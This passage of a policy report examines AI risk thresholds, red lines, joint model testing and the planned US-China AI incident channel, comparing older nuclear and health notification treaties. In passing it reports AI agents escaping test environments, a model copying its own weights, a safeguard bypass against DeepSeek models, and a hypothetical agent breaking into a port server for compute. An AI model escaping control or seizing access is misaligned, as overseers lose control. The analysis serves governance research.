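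The same label can mean different things in the company policies that METR quotes. Suppose a model gives meaningful help with a known biological weapon to a person who has taken one biology course. OpenAI would rate the model High, because the person has a "basic relevant technical background". Microsoft's High level concerned people with medium skill, such as a science education, and its Critical level covered a model that significantly lowers the barriers for a "low-skilled actor". If one biology course leaves a person low-skilled, Microsoft's policy would rate the model Critical, and an agreement between the two companies to hold back "Critical" models would cover it only at Microsoft.

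Some rivals' baselines are more alike than their wording suggests. OpenAI compares its models with the tools of 2021, and for the same comparison, Google DeepMind's threshold for CBRN weapons used a baseline "without generative AI". These baselines are nearly the same for a novice planning an attack. The two companies could probably agree on a single baseline easily, but they would still need a common task, group of volunteers and pass mark.

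Duties to respond to risk are more widely shared than tests for measuring it, because most of the shared duties involve paperwork. CSIS found four duties in all nine texts: writing a safety framework, assessing risks, reducing them, and publishing the framework, at least in summary. A company can do all four without agreeing with anyone about how dangerous its models are.

Such duties are worth having, partly because outsiders can check them. In September, a watchdog called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had promised, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Checking whether a company has published a document requires no laboratory testing, and a foreign government could do it as well as a local one.

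Duties to stop developing or releasing a model are weaker. METR found that nine of the twelve company policies include conditions for halting release, and eight include conditions for halting development. But each company sets its own conditions, as do signatories of the European Code. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. CSIS found no such requirement in the newer bills from California, Illinois, Michigan and New York.

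### What Seoul promised

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four joined later. Each company promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately reduced, and not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the model's risks below them. Each was also to publish its framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

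The companies made a strong promise to stop, but they did not agree on a common threshold for stopping. Each would set its own thresholds, with advice from bodies it trusted, including its home government where appropriate. CSIS thinks this flexibility probably reflects negotiation with the companies in the weeks before the summit. Far fewer companies might have signed stricter terms.

In a separate ministerial statement, 27 countries and the European Union agreed to work together to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and to develop proposals before the Paris summit. Their examples included a model that could meaningfully help non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, and one that could evade human oversight by copying itself without permission. The United States signed the statement, but China, which took part in the summit, did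 not.

By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR counted published policies from twelve of the twenty signatories, and nine of those policies had capability thresholds. The eight companies missing from METR's list included IBM, Mistral and all three Chinese signatories: Zhipu (now Z.ai), MiniMax and 01.AI. Z.ai has since helped to write the framework for open models that it published with Concordia AI, and Mistral has signed the European Code.

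Governments delivered less. The Paris summit's declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI set no common threshold, and China signed it but the United States and Britain did not. Both the United States and China endorsed the declaration from the Delhi summit in February 2026, which was mainly about spreading AI's benefits and also set no threshold. In Delhi, companies made new voluntary promises to share data on how people use AI and to test models in more languages. These aims are sensible but don't help anyone decide when to withhold a model.

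CSIS says the change is visible in the names of the summits and institutes alone. The AI Safety Summit, first held in Britain in 2023, became the AI Action Summit in Paris and then the AI Impact Summit in Delhi. The British AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, and its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

The institutes formed their own network, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten founding members included the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and the European Union, but not China. They agreed that risk assessments should be, among other things, transparent, comprehensive and reproducible. Reproducibility matters most for an operational threshold, but the members set no numerical standard for it and did not name any capability that should stop a release. In December 2025 they replaced "safety" in the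 network's name with "measurement, evaluation and science".

### Red lines without tests

Scientists have proposed firmer limits than governments have accepted. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings that brings together Chinese and Western experts, published a statement on red lines after a meeting in Beijing in March 2024. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, all of them prominent computer scientists. They signed as individuals, so their agreement binds no government. The statement has five red lines:

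- No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance.
- None should take actions to "unduly increase its power and influence".
- None should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or to violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
- None should be able to carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm".
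- None should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross one of the other lines.

The $3 billion cyberattack would cross the line on cyberattacks under almost any reading. The biological attack would probably cross the line on weapons, though the meaning of "substantially" is open to dispute. The escaped agent did not copy or improve itself, and it is unclear whether nine hours on extra servers "unduly" increased its power.

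Three of the five lines concern what a system is able to do, so a model could cross them without doing any harm. In the laboratory study described earlier, for example, a model copied what it had been told were its own weights to new servers. If nobody had approved that step, the model may already have crossed the line on copying. A ban on abilities needs a test that can distinguish a staged demonstration from a model that could survive by itself on the internet. The statement includes no such test, though its signatories called for methods to apply the lines in practice before there was a serious risk of crossing them. At a later meeting in Shanghai in July 2025, participants asked for red lines that were specific and verifiable.

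Campaigners launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025. More than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, signed it, along with over 70 organisations. Staff of competing companies also signed, including Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's head of security. The signatories asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 and to make sure the lines were "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms".

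The call itself does not set the lines, though its organisers give examples in the accompanying material, including AI control of nuclear weapons, mass surveillance and systems that copy themselves without permission. Leaving the list open presumably made the call easier to sign, but its signatories may have had quite different lines in mind. Less than four weeks before the deadline, governments have no general agreement of the kind it asked for.

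A new United Nations panel could at least improve the evidence. The General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026 over the objection of the United States. The panel is to write yearly "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" reports that exclude military uses. It could compare how researchers measure uplift, or explain why two definitions of loss of control lead to different verdicts, but it has no mandate to decide how much uplift is too much. Governments can discuss its findings at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the same resolution created and which is planned to meet for the first time in Geneva in July 2026.

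### Testing the same models

Joint testing is less ambitious than a red line, but it has produced actual results. In November 2024, the American and British institutes published a joint evaluation of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they had tested before its release. Each ran its own set of cybersecurity challenges:

| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best model used for comparison |
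|---|---|---|
| American institute, 40 public challenges | 32.5% | 35% |
| British institute, "apprentice" level challenges | 36% | 29% |

The new model was slightly behind the best existing one in the American tests but clearly ahead in the British tests. This doesn't necessarily mean that either institute made a mistake, because they used different challenges and small samples give noisy results. The American gap was a single challenge out of 40. But if the two governments had agreed to require extra safeguards for any model that beat all its predecessors at hacking, Britain would have required them and the United States would not, even though they were close allies with access to the same model.

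The international network has tried to remove such differences by having its members run the same tests. In its first exercise, institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model anyone can download, for general knowledge, invented facts and performance in several languages. They found that small differences in how they set up a test could change the score. Later exercises covered more languages and AI agents, including the agents' cyber abilities. The work is slow, and its early subjects had little to do with mass-casualty attacks. But a shared threshold would need consistent test methods, because a pass mark of 40 percent means little if one laboratory allows a model ten attempts at each task and another allows one.

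In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models with some external safeguards relaxed. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 refused to answer up to 70 percent of questions in a test of factual accuracy, while its own o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more mistakes. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to cooperate with simulated misuse. Each company learned things about its rival that it could not have learned from a published policy. But each used its own tests, and neither had committed to act if the other found a problem.

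A common judge would help more than mutual visits. CSIS reports that CAISI has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release, so five competitors let one government body examine their models. These agreements are voluntary and include no public threshold that would oblige a company to hold a model back. The federal framework for early access that followed in June 2026 is also voluntary. OpenAI has also invited in four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes procedures for settling disputes and limiting assessors' conflicts of interest.

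The British institute's Zero Energy range shows what an operational threshold might look like. Suppose several governments agreed to require the strictest safeguards for any model that breaks into the range without help in at least half its attempts. December's results would put GPT-5.6 Sol below that threshold and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra above it. The rule specifies a test, a numerical cutoff and a judge, and governments could apply it without estimating how many people might die.

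As with every good test, publishing the design would also make the results much less meaningful, because companies could train their models on it or train them to fail it. If AISI keeps the design secret, everyone else has to trust AISI. American companies evidently do, but a Chinese company would have to hand an unreleased model, with its safeguards off, to an institute of a government allied with the United States.

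American and Chinese testers already evaluate some of each other's models without anyone's consent. In September 2025, CAISI tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which it could download. When it used a common method of getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Shanghai AI Laboratory included American models in its 2025 tests, but it had to use the versions that companies offer to the public. American testers can strip the safeguards from an open Chinese model and measure everything it can do, but Chinese testers can't do this with a closed American model, and they learn little about its abilities when it refuses a request. As long as the leading American models stay closed and the leading Chinese ones stay open, a threshold based on ability would be much easier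 for Washington to check than for Beijing.

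## Have the United States and China agreed on what an AI incident is?

The United States and China have not agreed on what an AI incident is. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents, but neither has published a definition of an incident, a deadline for reporting one, or the name of the office that would answer. They also use different words for the technology. After the presidents met in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an agreement on military decisions that does not appear in China's published account of the meeting.

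### From Geneva to Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* compares that meeting to "setting up the table". The two governments published separate accounts of it and announced no concrete cooperation.

Six months later, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the American wording quoted in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026). This is still the two governments' most precise joint statement on AI, because it names one decision and requires a human to make it. But it gives neither side anything to report. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* credits the statement to five years of unofficial talks between American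 and Chinese experts. Brookings helped run those talks, so it isn't a neutral judge of their influence.

Official talks then stopped. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without another round.

After Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two presidents had agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI. In the remarks reported in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), Guo talked about developing AI and improving its governance but named no particular danger. The Americans were more specific. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* reports that Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks on a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state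 groups, and that Trump mentioned "guardrails" that may have concerned CBRN weapons. So in May the American side mostly had catastrophic misuse in mind, whereas the agreement the two governments announced in September was about a dialogue and incidents.

### The cargo ship

On 18 September, CNN reported that an AI error had nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site, retells the story. In the spring, during the war with Iran, an intelligence analyst in American special operations used an AI chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and troops had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found that it had no basis. The Pentagon declined to comment, and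 China's Foreign Ministry said it was not aware of the matter. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, criticized the technology industry for being too preoccupied with imaginary doomsdays to notice this danger.

Two days after CNN's report, Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York for eight hours. Huxiu's commentator thinks the near miss explains why AI got its own mechanism at those talks, but admits that neither government has linked the two. The timing is weak evidence for a link, because Reuters had already reported on 17 September that the two governments were planning talks on AI (AsiaOne, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, 2026).

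At the New York meeting, the Americans proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, as ABC News' *Bessent* (2026) reported. Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) reported that the negotiators kept chip export controls out of the talks, although China's Framework 3.0 counts such controls among AI's safety risks.

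### The September texts, word by word

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and the two governments published their summaries within a day of his departure. The American summary is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) presents the White House's wording on AI alongside that of China's State Council. The last row of this table comes from a separate Chinese account of the presidents' meeting, which Lonergan quotes.

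| | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next round | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Purpose of the channel | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |
| Dangers named | None | "misuse and abuse of AI"; AI "must be kept under human control" |

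The first four rows are so similar that the negotiators probably agreed on a common draft, and each side then used its own name for the technology. However, CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the two leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" rather than "artificial intelligence". If they did, Beijing did not follow that agreement in its own text.

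The difference may be harmless for now. Trump introduced "super intelligence" because he dislikes the word "AI", and his administration uses the two terms for the same thing. But most people who work on AI use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than any human, as do lawmakers who propose banning them. A later American official who didn't want to report an embarrassing mistake by an ordinary chatbot, such as the one that misjudged the cargo ship, could argue that the chatbot is not "SI", though it is plainly AI under the Chinese wording.

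The word "incident" is just as open to interpretation. Xinhua's short bulletin *Urgent* (2026) refers to "AI-related incidents", which is slightly broader still, because an incident can be related to AI without being caused by it. Chinese commentary uses *shijian* (事件), which can mean almost any event, accidental or not.

Only the Chinese side named misuse and human control as concerns. These sound like the catastrophic misuse and loss of control described in American and European laws, but Chinese documents don't always use "loss of control" in that sense.

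### What Bessent said about Shenzhen

In his New York speech on 10 November, Bessent said the new dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". According to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he also expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release. He said the channel was for "serious incidents", but neither government's September text includes the word "serious".

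Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Three accounts of what they said about AI have appeared, and they don't match.

China's account is the shortest. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and should ensure that AI "always remains under human control". It mentions neither military decisions nor the incident channel.

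Trump told NBC that he and Xi both wanted at least minimum guardrails but had not gone into what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

Bessent gave the most detailed account on American television the next day. AsiaOne quotes three versions of the promise he described:

- Humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes".
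- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
- No "major military operation" should start "without a human being involved".

The first version is much stricter than the others. If a patrol drone picked out a single truck and fired on it without human approval, the strike would break the first version of the promise, because firing is a military decision, but probably not the other two, because attacking one truck is hardly a major operation. Bessent was speaking in an interview and may not have chosen his words precisely, but the two armed forces would need to know which version applies.

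Beijing's account therefore neither confirms nor contradicts what Bessent said. Xinhua's report contains nothing about military operations, so it doesn't show whether Xi promised anything about them. But human control over AI in general would include human control over AI in war. Bessent's report is also plausible because China has taken a similar position elsewhere. Its ambassador for disarmament, Shen Jian, told a United Nations meeting in June that weapons should remain under human control.

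Trump and Xi also issued a declaration on global security with Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen. EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) reports that the meeting produced no new agreement on advanced technology. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Four things nobody has settled

The two governments have not said which events they would report. They could not report everything, because either of two recent counts would overwhelm an emergency line. Huxiu cites a British organisation that recorded 306 cases of AI slipping out of control in July 2026, or about ten a day. Stanford University's yearly AI index listed 362 AI incidents of all kinds in 2025. The gap probably reflects both real growth and differences in what the two organisations count.

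American officials have tried to narrow which incidents count, first to those that "could threaten national security" and then, in Bessent's November speech, to "serious" ones. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) adds that the channel would cover incidents involving each country's own models. Huxiu's commentator sees the main dispute as who judges what is serious, and says Beijing insists on equal treatment because it fears that Washington will set the threshold alone.

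The cargo ship case is a good test of any definition of an AI incident. The model was presumably American, and its error could have caused a clash between two nuclear powers. But nobody was hurt, no system escaped, and the analyst was using the chatbot for ordinary work. A rule based on casualties or loss of control would therefore miss the case, while a rule based on the danger of conflict would cover it. The second rule would also oblige Washington to tell Beijing that a chatbot's error had nearly led American troops to board a Chinese ship.

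It is also unclear who would send and receive the messages. Treasury Secretary Bessent leads for the United States, but a Treasury official who received a warning about a rogue program would have to find someone who could understand it. China had not clearly named anyone to run the channel when Huxiu's commentator wrote in late September. The arms control department handles AI within China's Foreign Ministry, while Washington divides the subject among the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon. Asia Society argues that neither government has an institution that combines the ability to evaluate models with national-security authority and access to the top leadership.

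The two governments have also been working on faster military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Either government could report a military AI incident through the military line or the AI safety channel, but the office responsible for each might assume that the other had sent the message.

The United States and China have no deadline for warning each other about an AI incident, and the right one depends on the event. If an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, the other country might have minutes to decide whether it was under attack. There might be days to give a warning if a model had helped someone plan an attack.

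Finally, nobody has said what a government should do when it receives a warning. Suppose the United States tells China that an American AI agent is loose in the network of a Chinese power company. China could cut off the network at once, or leave it running while the American engineers who know the agent try to stop it. It could announce the intrusion or keep quiet. It might also be tempted to copy the agent and study it, and an American official who expected this would have a strong reason not to warn China.

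### What the experts proposed

In September, two participants in the unofficial dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019 published more specific proposals, which are described in a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. Melanie Sisson of Brookings argued that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai proposed banning AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. He also wanted protections for energy, finance and healthcare.

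Jiang urged the two countries to define "meaningful human control" together, because otherwise each could use the phrase to justify a different degree of machine autonomy. Bessent's three versions suggest that Jiang's concern was justified.

His military hotline would deal only with AI incidents. One government could use it to tell the other that an unusual operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. The last of these messages is the most useful because it lets a government call before it knows what has happened. Neither government has publicly endorsed these proposals.

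Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, prefer something more modest. Logogram outlines a "lightweight, but formalized" system for notification and sharing information. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, would add regular meetings, modeled on a 1998 agreement under which the two countries' armed forces discuss safety at sea. They find that such dialogues last when the meetings are regular, the subject stays narrow and both sides benefit. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, also want regular talks in place before a crisis.

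Sceptics doubt that Chinese officials would answer a hotline in a crisis. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University notes that they refused American calls in February 2023, when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States. She explains that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leaders have settled on a response, which may take days. A delay that long would make a hotline useless for an incident that unfolds in minutes.

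An earlier call went better. In 2020, when Chinese officers feared a surprise American attack, the Americans reportedly used a military telephone link to reassure them, according to an article in Lawfare. In 2023, by contrast, the Americans were demanding an explanation. An AI channel would probably work best for offering reassurance, with the country whose system has gone wrong calling the other to say so.

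Lonergan thinks people should judge the September agreement as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals more transparent to each other. It has no way to enforce or verify compliance and would not slow AI development in either country. Judged that way, it doesn't need a perfect definition of an AI incident, but each side still has to know when the other expects a call.

### How older agreements decided when to call

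Negotiators have solved versions of this problem before, for nuclear weapons, reactors and epidemics.

| | What has to be reported | How fast | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet accidents agreement, 1971 | Unexplained nuclear incidents that could create a risk of nuclear war | "Immediately" | Each side acts so as to avoid misinterpretation, and may ask questions |
| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, 1987 | Mainly events that treaties list, such as missile launches | For long-range missiles, at least 24 hours ahead (from 1988) | Usually nothing |
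| Convention on nuclear accidents, 1986 | Radioactive releases that may cross a border and matter for safety there | "Forthwith" | The sender answers follow-up questions where it can |
| International Health Regulations, 2005 | Events for which two of four answers are yes | Within 24 hours of the assessment | The World Health Organization assesses the event and can offer help |
| US–China AI channel, 2026 | "SI incidents" or "AI incidents" | Not published | Not published |

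The 1971 agreement grew out of arms control talks. According to a history on the Federation of American Scientists' website, one working group dealt with exchanging information after a nuclear incident, while another improved the hotline between Washington and Moscow. The two governments signed both resulting agreements on the same day. Together, these established when to send a warning and improved the existing line for sending it, whereas Washington and Beijing have so far announced only a line.

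Two features of the 1971 agreement's wording are worth copying. It covers any "unexplained" incident involving a possible nuclear detonation, so a government has to notify the other side even if it doesn't know the cause. It also bases the duty to notify on the risk of war rather than the number of casualties. Lawfare's article proposes a similar agreement for AI. The weakness is that the government that had the embarrassing accident also judges whether it could lead to war.

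The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow don't require anyone to decide whether an event is "serious". A missile test, for example, is either on the schedule or not. Staff are on duty day and night to send messages in a fixed format, and most of the messages are routine. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) traces the idea to a report by a group under Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner, who wanted the superpowers to voluntarily exchange information about actions that the other might misread.

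For AI, a comparable notice might state that a company will run a large test of autonomous hacking agents next Tuesday from a specified set of internet addresses. If one of the agents escaped, the other country would already know whose it was. In *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, Al-Sayed (2026) argues that designing a fixed format would also help because the two governments would first have to think through the technical and organisational questions behind it.

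The 1986 convention followed the Chernobyl nuclear disaster. The reactor exploded on 26 April, but the Soviet government admitted it only on 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout. The convention requires a state to report an accident if radioactive material has crossed or may cross a border and could be of "radiological safety significance" for another state. It sets no numerical threshold for "significance", so here too the state where the accident happened decides whether it qualifies.

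Regulators got a common scale in 1990, the International Nuclear Event Scale. It runs from 0 to 7, and each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below. The scale covers near misses, since an event that harms nobody can still score up to 3 if enough safety systems failed. Countries share information about events rated 2 or above, normally within 24 hours. But the scale is mainly for informing the public, and a rating does not trigger the convention.

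The duty to warn other countries should be separate from the severity rating, because the rating can come too late. Japan rated the Fukushima accident of March 2011 at level 5 after a week and raised it to the maximum of 7 after a month. If other countries had been entitled to a warning only at level 7, they would have waited that month. An AI agreement that required a report only above 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage could have the same fault, because counting the dead takes time and adding up the losses takes longer.

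### Four questions for an AI incident

The International Health Regulations handle uncertainty better. An official who learns of an outbreak has to answer four questions:

1. Is its impact on public health serious?
2. Is it unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

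If at least two of the four answers are yes, as in 11 of the 16 possible combinations, the government must notify the World Health Organization. None of the questions requires a count of victims. The official also doesn't have to get every answer right. If three answers are yes, the government must still notify even if one of them should have been no.

The same method could work for AI. Suppose an American company's AI agent needs more computing power for a task. It leaves its test environment, breaks into a scheduling server at a Chinese container port and uses the server's spare capacity for 11 hours. Cranes slow down, 40 ships leave late, and the delay costs about $3 million. Nobody is hurt. The company's engineers stop the agent but can't tell whether it left anything behind.

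| Adapted question | Answer for the invented port |
|---|---|
| Did the AI do serious harm, or could it easily have done so? | Debatable: the loss was small, but the agent could have halted the port |
| Did it do something its operators did not expect? | Yes |
| Did it affect systems in another country, or could it? | Yes |
| Could another government mistake it for a deliberate act and respond? | Yes, since the intrusion came from American servers at night |

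The fourth question, about how other governments might react, changes most, because the feared reaction is a trade ban in the health regulations and retaliation in the case of AI. With three answers clearly yes, Washington would have to tell Beijing within a day, even if the seriousness of the harm were disputed. Under California's law the company would probably have nothing to report, because nobody was injured.

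An official who wanted to stay silent could still argue that the incident was not unexpected, because AI agents have been leaving their test environments all year, and that no government retaliates over late ships. That would leave one yes, or two if the official conceded that the agent could have halted the port. The test replaces a vague dispute about "seriousness" with narrower ones, but it can't ensure honest answers.

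The health regulations partly make up for this by letting the World Health Organization act on reports from other sources and ask the government concerned to verify them. The government has 24 hours to give a first reply. In the invented case, port engineers might find the agent before Washington calls. Beijing could then ask whether the agent was American, and would learn something even if Washington didn't answer.

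The questions would also need limits on what counts as harm. If the fake massacre video from the earlier example came from an American model and drew crowds into the streets in China, China would answer yes to the first and third questions and expect a warning. The United States would probably classify the video as speech and refuse to discuss it.

Governments should have to report some events without first answering questions about them. They must already report a single case of smallpox, or of a new type of human influenza, whatever they think of its importance. An AI version of this rule could have a similar short list. The natural first entry would be an AI system interfering with nuclear command networks, since Sisson and Jiang both put those networks at the centre of their proposals.

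### The companies know first

Al-Sayed raises an objection that applies to every version of the channel. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers carry messages about things governments do themselves. A government knows when it will launch a missile, because its own officers give the order. But private companies control the most advanced AI, and American companies share their models with the government voluntarily. Some of this year's break-ins by AI models became known only because the companies reported them.

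OpenAI told the Australian government that its model had visited the Medicare portal 84 days after it happened. If the portal had been Chinese and OpenAI had taken as long to tell Washington, US officials would have had nothing to report over the hotline for 12 weeks. California's law gives companies 15 days to report most incidents and doesn't require the state to pass the reports on. Even if a company obeyed that law, a rule giving Washington 24 hours to notify Beijing after learning of an incident could therefore be met by a message sent more than two weeks after the incident.

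Private companies also run most American nuclear power stations, and the Soviet Union was secretive about its state-owned reactors. The international duty to report works in the United States because federal rules require a power station's operator to tell the regulator within an hour of declaring an emergency. So the objection is a good one against a channel with no domestic reporting law behind it, but much weaker if there is such a law. Al-Sayed similarly concludes that the nuclear model is pointless for AI unless governments regulate the companies. She also fears that confidential messages between governments could hide a developer's failures from the public.

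Such a law would not help much with models that anyone can download. In the interview where he described the Shenzhen promise, Bessent also said people were using "dangerous" Chinese AI models in cyberattacks. When a criminal runs a downloaded model on rented computers in a third country, the developer has no record of it. Beijing could not report the attack even if it wanted to, because it would know less about it than the victim.

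In these cases, the country under attack would have to notify the country where the model was built. The 1971 agreement contains a precedent. Besides reporting accidents with its own weapons, each superpower had to tell the other when its warning systems detected unidentified objects, or when something seemed to be interfering with those systems, if this could create a risk of war. Similarly, an American hospital's security staff could detect an attack and Washington could report it to Beijing, if it was willing to do so before deciding whom to blame.

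## Does vague wording help or hinder agreement?

Vague wording helps rivals start talking and agree on which dangers matter. It becomes harmful when one side's restraint depends on the other's promise, because neither side can tell whether the other is complying. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this problem by combining a broad ban with a precise list of chemicals, but copying that design for AI would be harder than it looks.

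### Why negotiators leave things vague

Constructive ambiguity is wording that negotiators leave vague on purpose so that parties who disagree can sign the same text. The United States and China used it in 1979, when they established diplomatic relations. In the English version of their joint statement, the United States "acknowledges" the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China. The Chinese version uses *chengren* (承认), which usually means "recognise". The two governments have argued about the difference ever since, but have kept embassies in each other's capitals. Whether or not anyone planned it, their September 2026 texts on AI seem to differ in a similar way, with "super intelligence" in one and "AI" in the other.

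*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) argues that vague treaty terms are usually deliberate rather than the result of bad drafting. One of its examples is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members must "pursue negotiations in good faith" on nuclear disarmament. The treaty sets no deadline or limit on warheads, so states with thousands of warheads and states with none could both sign it.

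Vagueness could help with AI in the same way. Suppose Beijing wants to ban any model that raises an untrained person's success rate on a dangerous task by 10 percentage points, while Washington would accept no threshold below 30. Rather than argue about the number for years, they could sign a text about "significant" help now, start exchanging test results, and return to the number when both know more. *Constructive Ambiguity*, a law review article on contracts that uses intellectual property licences as its example, lists similar benefits: vague terms spare the parties from bargaining over remote possibilities, let them close deals that would otherwise fail, and preserve trust. But companies can usually take a contract dispute to court, and there is no court that both Washington and Beijing would obey.

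Precise wording can also give away secrets. By the 1990s, Western governments knew that the Soviet Union had developed the Novichoks, a new group of nerve agents. *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) says those governments did not try to add them to the list of chemicals in the treaty they were negotiating, because they feared exposing their intelligence sources and drawing the world's attention to a new kind of weapon. AI negotiators would have the same worry. If American officials proposed a ban on models that can break into one particular type of power-station controller, their Chinese counterparts would guess that the Americans had seen a model do it.

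Loose wording may also last longer when technology changes. In one experiment, 450 lawyers and law students advised on an imaginary treaty that restricted certain satellites. Some read very specific definitions and others read more general ones. The satellite in question was either an ordinary one or a kind the drafters had not foreseen. People with the specific version readily concluded that the treaty restricted the ordinary satellite, but tended to conclude that it allowed the new kind. People with the general version tended to conclude that it restricted both, even when their client was a government eager to launch.

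General wording differs from vague wording, though. A ban on "vehicles" in a park is general, and it covers electric scooters even if they were invented after the council wrote it. A ban on "large vehicles" is vague, because people can disagree about whether a van counts. In AI policy, "any AI system" is general, while "significant help" is vague. The experiment therefore supports broad categories more than words like "significant". Its general treaty also contained some vague terms, so it can't show the effect of vagueness alone.

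### What a precise text adds

Vague rules can work in national law because a court decides what they mean. If a driver denies that he drove recklessly, a judge decides whether he did. As Abbott and colleagues point out, states seldom have such a judge, so the governments bound by a vague rule usually interpret it themselves.

Suppose the two governments have signed the text about "significant" help, and a trial shows that an American model raises novices' success by 15 points. Washington says this isn't significant, and Beijing says it is. Six months later a Chinese model gets the same result, and the two governments swap arguments. If the text had set a limit of 10 points, neither could have switched positions without admitting that it wanted to change the rule.

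States often write precise security agreements. In *Explaining Away the Human Rights Dummy*, Koremenos (2012) sorted a random sample of international agreements by how precise they were. Of the security agreements, 36 percent were very precise and 19 percent were vague to some degree. For human rights agreements, the figures were 15 and 39 percent. Koremenos also reports that precise agreements are less likely to give an international body the power to settle disputes, which may be because states write most carefully when they expect no judge. The sample includes only completed agreements, so it can't show how many negotiations failed because a party insisted on precise terms.

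The effect of wording on behaviour is hard to measure because states use their vaguest language for the promises they least want to keep. A state that breaks a vague promise might have broken a clear one too. Linos and Pegram (2016), in *The Language of Compromise in International Agreements*, found an unusual case that largely avoids this problem. In 1991 a handful of practitioners drafted the Paris Principles, a set of standards for national human rights institutions, in a couple of days. Governments adopted the text without weakening it, so which provisions were firm and which were flexible didn't simply reflect what governments found easy or hard.

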